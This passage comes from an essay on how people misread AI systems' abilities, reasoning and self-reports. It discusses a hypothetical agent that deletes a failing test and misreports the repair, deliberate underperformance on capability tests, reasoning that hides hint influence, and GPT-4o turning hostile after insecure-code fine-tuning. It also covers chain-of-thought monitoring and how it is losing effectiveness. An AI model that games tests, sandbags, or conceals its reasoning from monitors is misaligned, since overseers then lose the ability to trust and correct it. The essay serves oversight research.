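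To test this, the researchers showed each participant one of ChatGPT's results and asked for a new prediction about a different, hard problem. Participants raised their predictions more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. The effect of difficulty was about twice as large for successes as for failures. In the regression, when the share of people who had failed a problem was 80 percentage points higher, a success on it raised predictions by about 13 points more.

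Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this irrational. Someone who knows nothing about an AI may have no better starting point than what people find hard. It would be more worrying if people kept this assumption after seeing plenty of evidence against it.

### Giving the AI a name

In a second experiment, participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw each time whether the one they chose solved it. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to the person and the high-school problems to the AI.

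The researchers presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They presented it to the other 58 as a "black box", with instructions that made no reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was also less common in the Morgan group (55%, compared with 73%).

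The model predicts this pattern. If ability is a single quantity, an AI that beats people at high-school maths must also beat them at grade-school maths, so an observer who projects completely will never settle on using it for just one of them. Participants who thought of the AI as a black box could more easily notice that it was better than people at one and worse at the other.

The result for handing everything to the AI is fairly solid because it also appeared in an earlier sample of 309 people, but the improvement in the best choice did not appear there. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging how hard the two kinds of problem were for people, and they labelled the problems by school level in the second sample. This is plausible, but the evidence for the improvement then comes from 117 people. The black-box description also made participants expect less of the AI from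 the start, though this explained only part of the difference in how many handed it everything.

An overseer's agent may well have a name and describe its work in the first person. These features could encourage her to treat its ability as a single quantity, even if she would never call it human.

### A chatbot's absurd mistakes

People also judge an AI by how human its mistakes are. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot for parents that picks its replies from a set of human-checked answers. When Dewey misunderstands a question, it gives a sound answer to a different one. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

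The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three went well and the last two failed. Half the participants saw failures that other parents had rated as reasonable misunderstandings, and the other half saw equally useless but less reasonable ones. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen the reasonable mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, or about 15 people and 6.

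Dewey matches questions to answers by its own measure of similarity, so an absurd mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that Dewey is often wrong. Most of its answers are very useful. But Dreyfuss and Raux did not check whether chatbots that make absurd mistakes also make more mistakes overall. A parent who didn't know how Dewey worked had some reason to be put off by the baby food answer.

### When a better model does worse

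People's assumptions about ability also affect which jobs they give an AI. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will get another right. They collected 18,972 examples of this, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

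For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants left their estimates unchanged. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, should do little to change anyone's view of its arithmetic. The revisions participants did make were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict many of them. BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

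Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how a more capable model can do worse in use. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user correctly gives the weaker model only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The same user sees the stronger model solve advanced problems, assumes it can do all of maths, and gives it questions from all three subjects. If each subject has the same number of questions, the stronger model gets a third of them wrong.

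The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to estimate what people would expect of each model and scoring how well those expectations matched its results. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569). When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379) and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the best (0.392).

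With that weighting, the score mostly measures how much people would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4's mistakes were harder to predict than Alpaca's, but the score barely reflects how many fewer mistakes GPT-4 made. The difference in predictability is also small and depends on BERT's estimates of what people would think. The imaginary example is sound, but these figures are weak evidence that anyone was worse off with GPT-4.

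### Do newer models still fail at easy things?

All those models are now obsolete, and the best of their successors have achieved breakthroughs in fields like mathematics and programming. Yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that even these models still make mistakes on questions most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

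The exam has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. On a single try, the top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. When they had to answer every question in a family correctly on repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%. The best model scored 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

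These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd. Even so, an overseer who has watched a model do advanced mathematics can't assume it will read a sign correctly every time.

What people find hard is sometimes a good guide to what an AI will find hard. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on predicting the results of scientific experiments, and they did better on the ones that human experts rated as easier to predict. The models' own difficulty ratings were a worse guide to their accuracy. People and models also respond similarly to difficulty in content-moderation dilemmas, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025).

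It is hard to predict where models will resemble people. *CogGym* (2026) compared models' answers with people's in experiments from 100 papers on subjects such as moral judgement and physical reasoning. Within a single subject, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others. An overseer who finds that a model reasons like a person in one moral dilemma can't assume it will in the next.

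People may cope with jaggedness better once they can see the pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with errors planted in either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Their bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

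Errors on simple diagrams lowered their opinion of AI's usefulness slightly more. But these participants had seen ten results in order of difficulty, whereas those who predicted ChatGPT's maths had seen only one. With ten, they could see which diagrams the tool got wrong, so they had less need to guess from what people find hard.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

People who assume that an AI finds the same things hard as they do can misjudge its goals. Suppose the test-deleting agent fixed several difficult bugs and then deleted a test for a bug that any beginner could fix. The overseer infers from the difficult fixes that the agent is highly skilled. She thinks a programmer that skilled would rarely fail at something so simple, so she concludes that the agent didn't want to fix the bug.

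Her conclusion depends heavily on that last step. Suppose she starts with a 5% suspicion that the agent is unwilling, and an unwilling agent would certainly leave the fault alone. If she thinks a willing agent would fail to fix it only 2% of the time, her suspicion rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 72%. If willing agents actually fail at such tasks 20% of the time, as ChatGPT 3.5 did with easy maths, it should rise only to about 21%. Most of her suspicion would then come from overestimating how easy the fault is for the agent to fix.

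She can make the reverse mistake with tasks that people find hard. If an agent doesn't report a subtle security flaw, she may assume it missed the flaw, as most programmers would have, even if it found the flaw and kept quiet. This is a particular concern for developers who test models for dangerous skills, because a model that deliberately did badly would seem safer than it was.

An AI's successes can also mislead an observer. A person who rewrote thousands of lines of code overnight to get around a restriction must have wanted to very badly. An AI agent might do the same in minutes, as readily as it would fix a typo. From the amount of work, the observer can therefore infer much less about how strongly the agent is pursuing a goal, or what it would give up to achieve it.

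The overseer can test whether an agent is unable or unwilling to do a task by keeping the task the same and changing what success leads to. An unwilling agent would succeed if success served its aims, whereas one that lacks the ability would fail regardless. For example, she can tell the agent in some runs that a good result will lead to more restrictions on it. If it fails mainly in those runs, that is evidence of unwillingness. Failures that depend on the wording of the request or the layout of a picture, whatever the consequences, suggest a gap in its abilities instead.

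She should also run the same task several times. One success shows that the agent has the ability, at least under those conditions, but it doesn't show that the earlier failures were deliberate. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the top five models reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they evidently had the abilities but used them inconsistently. Misreading a picture is a simpler explanation for such lapses than a model playing its character badly.

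Repeated failure is harder to interpret, because an agent that is unwilling to do the task under every condition she tries will look unable to do it. Fine-tuning the agent on a few examples of correct repairs may help. If that makes it reliable, it probably had most of the skill already, though she still wouldn't know why it hadn't used it.

To find out why the agent deleted the test, she could run the job again without giving it permission to delete files. If the agent then repairs the fault, it was already able to, and deleting the test was a shortcut. If it keeps failing, inability becomes the more likely reason it didn't repair the fault the first time. She would still have to explain why the agent reported that the repair was complete.

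## Reading an AI's written reasoning as if it were thought

The overseer can read the agent's written reasoning to find out why it reported a complete repair. This reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that many models produce before they answer. Suppose the agent wrote that the test checks an old rule and can be removed. A programmer who wrote that in a notebook would have made an honest mistake at worst, and the overseer may conclude the same about the agent.

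A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it, including the model's own reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore affect what the model writes next, and models often get more answers right with it. But the model does a great deal of calculation for each piece and writes down almost none of it. The overseer will misread the agent if the text leaves out what led to the deletion, or if the agent uses its sentences differently from how a person would.

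### Guessing which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. They had the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solve 15 simple school maths problems. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning, left the rest in place and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something clearly different, the later sentence depended on the deleted one.

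Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about these texts. For each question, they had to choose which of four marked sentences, if removed, would change a marked later sentence. Although they could see how the changed sentence would begin, they chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

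One problem asks how many metres James runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning restates these facts, continues with "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and soon notes that each sprint is 60 metres. This note depends on the remark about breaking the problem down. Without that remark, the model instead began to consider what it should find first. A reader would naturally think that the note depends on the restated facts, because they include the length of a sprint.

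After the researchers deleted the restatement, the model could still read the length of a sprint in the problem itself. So the test counts a sentence as important only if nothing else can replace it. If two colleagues both tell someone that a meeting has moved, neither message is important by this standard, because either one would have been enough. Some participants may therefore have been right that the model used a sentence, even though it could have done without it.

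Many of the deletions probably also changed only the order or style of the reasoning. The models solved all 15 problems, and the order in which a model mentions the facts doesn't change the answer that James runs 540 metres. But these changes can still mislead a reader. In a problem about the price of some glasses, the model wrote "Wait, is that right?" after working out the total. When the researchers deleted the opening words "Okay, let's see", it went straight to its conclusion. A reader would take the question as a sign of doubt about the calculation, but whether the model wrote it depended on a filler phrase 17 sentences earlier.

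The most popular answer was somewhat more accurate than a single reader's, but it was no more accurate when more readers agreed on it. At least half the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, and that answer was right 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but this can't be correct, because 42% of 25 is ten and a half questions.) When Levy and colleagues included questions with less agreement, the most popular answer was still right 40% of the time.

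Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and only 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. They may have followed a rule that works for human reasoning but often led to the wrong sentence in Qwen-3's, such as looking for the sentence with the relevant number.

The problems may have been so easy that the models hardly needed to write anything down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which planted errors in models' reasoning, reports that the effect of written reasoning on the answer depends on how hard the task is. Readers might therefore do better with harder problems, where more of the text affects the answer.

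An overseer also has an easier task than the participants. If the agent's reasoning includes a plan to delete the test before anyone notices the failure, she can be alarmed without knowing which sentences led to which others.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the calculations inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two routes working in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

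When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This was partly right, since the model did use a memorised sum of 6 and 9, but the researchers had found that it used a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1.

Most readers would accept the model's description of how it did the sum. The method it describes is correct, gives 95, and is the one they would use themselves, so simulating the model leads them to believe the description. Folk theory does too, because people can usually say how they did a sum a moment ago. But the model learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced correct sums. It learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and nothing in its training required those descriptions to match how it adds.

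Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B represents numbers as positions on circles and how it uses the same mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August.

When a model misdescribes how it did a sum, this does little harm if the method it describes gives the same answer as the one it used. Anthropic's researchers found a more worrying case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply 5 by a cosine it could not calculate, and told it that the user had got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine and multiplied it by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. The written reasoning looks like an ordinary calculation, so a reader would think the model had confirmed the user's answer independently.

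### What written reasoning leaves out

To measure how often models leave out of their written reasoning something that influenced their answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that somebody favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

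Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. For hints that invited the model to agree with somebody, the average was 53.9%. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so these figures depend partly on the method used.

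A model's final answer reveals even less than its reasoning. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 responses from the same data and found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of them. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are also much shorter than the reasoning and omit most of its content. Either way, an overseer who reads only the agent's report will miss many of the acknowledgements.

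Models can also fail to mention the influence of their own written reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted sentences in models' reasoning, including an instruction to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. The planted sentences affected the answers, but the models' later explanations were misleading because they did not mention this influence.

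*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a warning that hint tests can exaggerate how misleading the written reasoning is, though it describes any notable amount of misleading reasoning as dangerous. It also reports that models sometimes make a mistake in their written reasoning but still give the correct answer, because they corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

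Newer models still use simple hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning, but they have more trouble hiding their use of complicated ones. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They first put a wrong answer in the text around each question as a hint. GPT-5.5 chose that answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer with no hint. For the two least affected models, the difference was 3 points.

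The researchers then replaced the wrong answer with a rule the model had to use to calculate it. For most models, the rate of using the hint without mentioning it fell almost to the level expected with no hint. This is probably because a model can't do a long calculation without writing it down, which reveals that it used the hint. Some models may also have been unable to work out the hint, or unwilling to use it. That would still be reassuring, because a model that can't work out a harmful plan silently must either write the plan down or act without one.

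However, models differ in how much they can do without written reasoning. Most of the eleven models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed it. An overseer can't assume that a task that forces one model to write out its reasoning will force another to do so.

Training also affects how a model describes what influenced it. Dhoot and colleagues examined publicly released versions of OLMo-3 from several stages of its training. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After further training on people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. The study covers only one family of models, but it shows that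 a model's reasoning can become harder to interpret while its behaviour improves.

### Whether explanations help people predict

An incomplete explanation can still be useful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision in a similar case, for instance a patient of a different age, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

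gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained useful information.

Most of that information did not depend on a model's self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision, the average gains for the five model families were 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The difference is small but appeared in every family, and Mayne and colleagues see it as evidence that models have some special knowledge of how they decide. Still, a sensible reason from another model helped almost as much, which suggests that ordinary reasons are a fair guide to many of these decisions.

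About 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, and most with diagnosing diabetes, where it was 43%. An overseer's questions about what an AI values are closer to the moral dilemmas.

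The predictors were all models, which may use explanations differently from people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that models used as predictors often solve the task themselves and hardly use the explanation. Solving the task themselves can't account for the gains Mayne and colleagues found, because it would help the predictors equally with and without an explanation. But this finding is a reason to test people as well.

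In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Reading GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. The study is small and GPT-4 is now old, but a large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy is what we would expect if people accept explanations because they sound right. A model used in place of the volunteers agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time, so results from AI predictors may not apply to people.

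An observer can check an explanation by changing the supposed cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. They suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only one when they were changed to "a" and "b". In models that write out their reasoning, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from that text.

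### Why reading the reasoning is becoming less reliable

Overseers can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent, even if the reasoning is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes, calls this method imperfect but promising. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that it can be far more effective than watching only what a model does and says.

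Reading a model's reasoning works best if developers reward the model for its results and never judge the reasoning itself, because training then gives it no direct incentive to hide anything there. OpenAI has tried to follow this rule since its first reasoning models. But in *An Alien Mind*, an essay calling for more caution in AI development, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing".

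Part of the problem is that models now reason while they use tools and exchange messages with people and other AIs. Developers have to judge many of those messages during training, which is hard to do without also influencing the reasoning mixed in with them. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. And they can do more without writing anything down, so the long calculations that revealed the hints may reveal less in future.

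*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, describes the same trend. Monitoring Astra by reading its reasoning was substantially less effective than it had been with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could do much more without written reasoning and had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning.

Pachocki also warns that reasoning that seems well-intentioned may not stay trustworthy. If developers train the model hard enough to achieve very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its reasoning towards whatever achieves them. The test-deleting agent could then write about honesty and careful engineering and still conclude each time that the inconvenient test was outdated.

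If an agent's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive its overseer, she still has good reason to stop the agent and investigate. But finding no such plan becomes weaker evidence that the agent has none as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki hopes developers can slow this decline, partly by combining written reasoning with information from inside the network.

### Apologies, confessions and feelings

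Suppose the overseer confronts the agent, and it replies that it is deeply sorry, that it panicked when the test kept failing, and that it will never do this again. The same reply from a colleague would be some evidence of regret. Its strength would depend on how much more often people apologise when they regret something than when they don't. If colleagues apologise 90% of the time when they are sorry and 30% of the time when they aren't, an apology triples the odds that a colleague is sorry.

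Training can remove that difference. If the people or models that rate the agent's answers score contrite replies higher, the agent will learn to apologise whenever somebody complains. It might then apologise 95% of the time whether or not it is going to change its behaviour, and the apology would be no evidence either way.

Training on human text can have the same effect, even if the model was never rewarded for apologising. The model has learned from many accounts by people who broke something and wrote that they had panicked or felt ashamed. It can produce those words in a similar situation, just as it described the schoolbook method for a sum it had done another way. The words are therefore poor evidence of whether the agent feels anything. But an overseer who imagines herself in the agent's place, and would have panicked, will find them convincing.

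Confessions seem more trustworthy than apologies because a person who confesses usually has something to lose, as when an employee risks her job by admitting that she hid a failure. An agent may face no comparable risk, and its training may even have rewarded it for admitting fault. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) names sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as one source of coherent but misleading explanations. An agent may therefore confess to a cover-up if the overseer's questions show that she suspects one.

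She can test for this by accusing the agent of a deletion it did not make. If it apologises and gives a motive for that too, its confession to the real deletion is weak evidence of why it acted. She should also ask more than once, because the same model can explain the same action differently each time.

An AI's confession is more useful if it contains facts an investigator can check. Suppose an agent caught weakening one test admits that it weakened two others. If the investigator finds them, she has learned something important, whatever produced the admission. She still needs separate evidence for the agent's explanation of why it weakened them.

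Training can also make self-reports more informative if it rewards accuracy instead of contrition. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their own behaviour, using experiments to determine the right answers. The models improved, even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. The overseer could ask her agent for similar predictions, such as whether it would still have deleted the test if the instructions had required a human to approve every deletion. She could then run the job with that instruction and see whether the agent was right. She could use a record of these results to judge how far to trust the agent's account of itself, at least on similar jobs.

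## A model trained on insecure code that turned hostile in general

A model that has learned from people's writing to say it panicked may also have learned how frightened, careless or spiteful people tend to behave. If it draws on this when it acts, an overseer could predict its behaviour by asking what sort of person would do what it just did, and what that person would do next. The best evidence that this can work comes from an experiment that trained a model on insecure code.

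In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published a study in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a simple programming task, and the assistant supplied code that an attacker could exploit, without mentioning the flaw.

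When the researchers then asked about other subjects, the model praised dictators and recommended crimes, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, and it sometimes wrote that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. When somebody wrote "hey I feel bored", it gave dangerous advice without explaining the risks, according to a summary by Evans quoted by Boing Boing (2025). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

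*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports such answers about 20% of the time for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions that make it easy for a model to express hostile views, so the rate is probably lower for ordinary requests. The method of fine-tuning also affects how widely the hostility spreads. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested two OpenAI models and two from the Chinese Qwen series, and all four gave worse answers to the eight questions after training on the insecure code.

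Betley and colleagues used two comparisons to find out what had caused the change. Models that they fine-tuned on secure code did not turn hostile, so extra training on programming wasn't enough to cause the hostility. They also kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. After training on this version, the model showed little of the general hostility. Writing flawed code for a class is helpful, so the same code no longer suggested that whoever wrote it was careless or malicious.

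### What researchers expected

Few researchers seem to have reasoned this way in advance, though anyone could have. Before publishing, the team mixed the real results into a long list of other plausible ones and asked AI safety researchers how surprising each would be. According to Evans, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

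The respondents didn't know which results were real, so hindsight couldn't affect their ratings. But rating surprise is easier than forecasting, so we can't tell from the survey what they would have predicted without a list. The survey also doesn't show that human-like reasoning failed. The respondents may have thought of fine-tuning as adjusting a machine, so they never asked what sort of person hides flaws in code. Someone who did ask could still have predicted the wrong result, because the most likely answer might be a careless programmer, who wouldn't usually admire Hitler.

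In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on later results, Evans suggests that training gave the model a reason to behave maliciously in code and no reason to stay well-behaved elsewhere. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's training rewarded it for reaching the coin and never penalised it for just going right. Evans's suggestion explains why the hostility could spread but not why it did, since a model that wrote insecure code and remained pleasant about everything else would have fitted the training examples equally well.

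### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for why training on insecure code made the model hostile in general. In the first stage of training, a network learns to predict text. One of their examples is a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, the network has to represent what each of them wants and knows. After training on enough such text, it can write as many different characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and the AI systems in films and novels.

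Later training selects one of these characters, the assistant that answers users, and refines it. The network is then like an author writing the assistant as a character. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but reasonable to attribute them to the character.

They derive a rule for predicting the effects of training, which is to ask what sort of character would answer a given request with the reply that training encourages. Training should then make the assistant more like that character in general.

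Made-up numbers show how this would work for insecure code. Suppose the network puts a 90% weight on the assistant being competent and decent, 9% on it being careless and 1% on it being malicious. A decent assistant leaves an unmentioned flaw in 1% of its programs, a careless one in 20% and a malicious one in 50%. Multiplying each weight by the matching rate and rescaling gives 28%, 56% and 16% after one flawed program. After three, the weight on the malicious character is 63% and the weight on the decent one is almost zero. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters would have supplied it about equally often, so the weights would hardly have changed.

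Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic closely. By this arithmetic, 6,000 examples would make the malicious character practically certain, but GPT-4o gave hostile answers only about a fifth of the time. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence is too weak to support the strict version, in which fine-tuning only updates these weights. The rule is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

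It also makes sense of some odder results. A model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s, when people might have used such names. Evans's team trained another model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite composer, that a check for dangerous content would not have flagged. According to Qureshi, who interviewed Evans, the model inferred that the facts described Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him.

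### "I don't know" and "I can't say"

Companies often give a model confidential instructions. A developer could train the model to answer questions about them with "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both replies keep the secret, but a person who knows the instructions and says "I don't know" is lying, while one who says "I can't say" is being discreet. Marks and colleagues use the rule to predict that training a model to say "I don't know" will make the assistant more likely to lie about other things, so they recommend "I can't say".

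They offer this as a prediction and cite no experiment that tests it. They also describe how such a prediction could fail. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Users would see the same denial either way, but Bob's is sincere, so there may be no dishonest character to cause trouble in other conversations.

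The overseer can apply the rule to the agent that deleted a failing test. If training rewarded the agent for deleting tests when users had asked for repairs, the rule predicts that it will also cut corners in other work, such as checking invoices. If the training instructions allowed it to delete tests, the rule predicts that the behavior won't spread. She can test the first prediction by giving the agent invoices that are easy to approve without reading. If it checks them all properly, the deletion was probably a narrower habit.

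### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have also looked for the characters inside these models. In 2025, an OpenAI team looked for features in versions of GPT-4o that had turned hostile. Features are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature controlled the bad behaviour most strongly, and the team could increase or reduce that behaviour by turning the feature up or down. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Qureshi reports that in one OpenAI replication, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

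*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a more direct test on a small Qwen model. Harmful training in four unrelated subjects affected the same few patterns of activity, which the model already had before that training. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the model gave bad answers 27.7% of the time. When the researchers removed the patterns from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate was zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had received no harmful training, the rate rose as high as 45.4%. These results suggest that the patterns very probably cause the bad answers in this model.

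*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in four other models. Turning up a single feature made a well-behaved model give bad answers up to 62% of the time, and similar adjustments made hostile models behave almost normally. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that fine-tuning reuses functions that individual neurons, the units that make up a network, had already learned in the first stage of training.

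Models also reuse what they have learned about emotions. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts, and could change the model's behaviour by adjusting them. Each pattern is active when its emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether the text concerns a fictional character, the user or the model. The patterns therefore don't represent a lasting mood, and they don't show that the model feels anything.

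Simulating a model's mind can still help an observer predict its behavior. Marks and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing a Pokémon game, and that its decisions seemed to get worse at those times. An observer who took the panic at face value would have expected worse decisions.

Some of this evidence may make the account look better supported than it is. Marks and colleagues warn that features from the first stage of training may be easier to recognise than those added later, in which case researchers will mostly find features that fit the account. Later training does add some features, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

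### Explaining and predicting

Marks and colleagues published their account in February 2026, a year after the insecure-code experiment, and chose many of their examples from results they already knew. They don't claim to have originated the general idea, which others had discussed since 2022. So the idea predates the experiment, but the survey suggests it hadn't led many researchers to expect the outcome.

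The rule is easier to apply once the result is known, because the same reply can fit several characters. Wrong answers to medical questions, for instance, might come from a malicious character or a sarcastic one. The rule gives little help in predicting which one training will produce.

Later experiments have supported the account but have not tested it very severely. Insecure code also made newer models hostile, but by then researchers expected it to. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably turn a model hostile, though the account might lead one to expect that it would. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did, even in other models.

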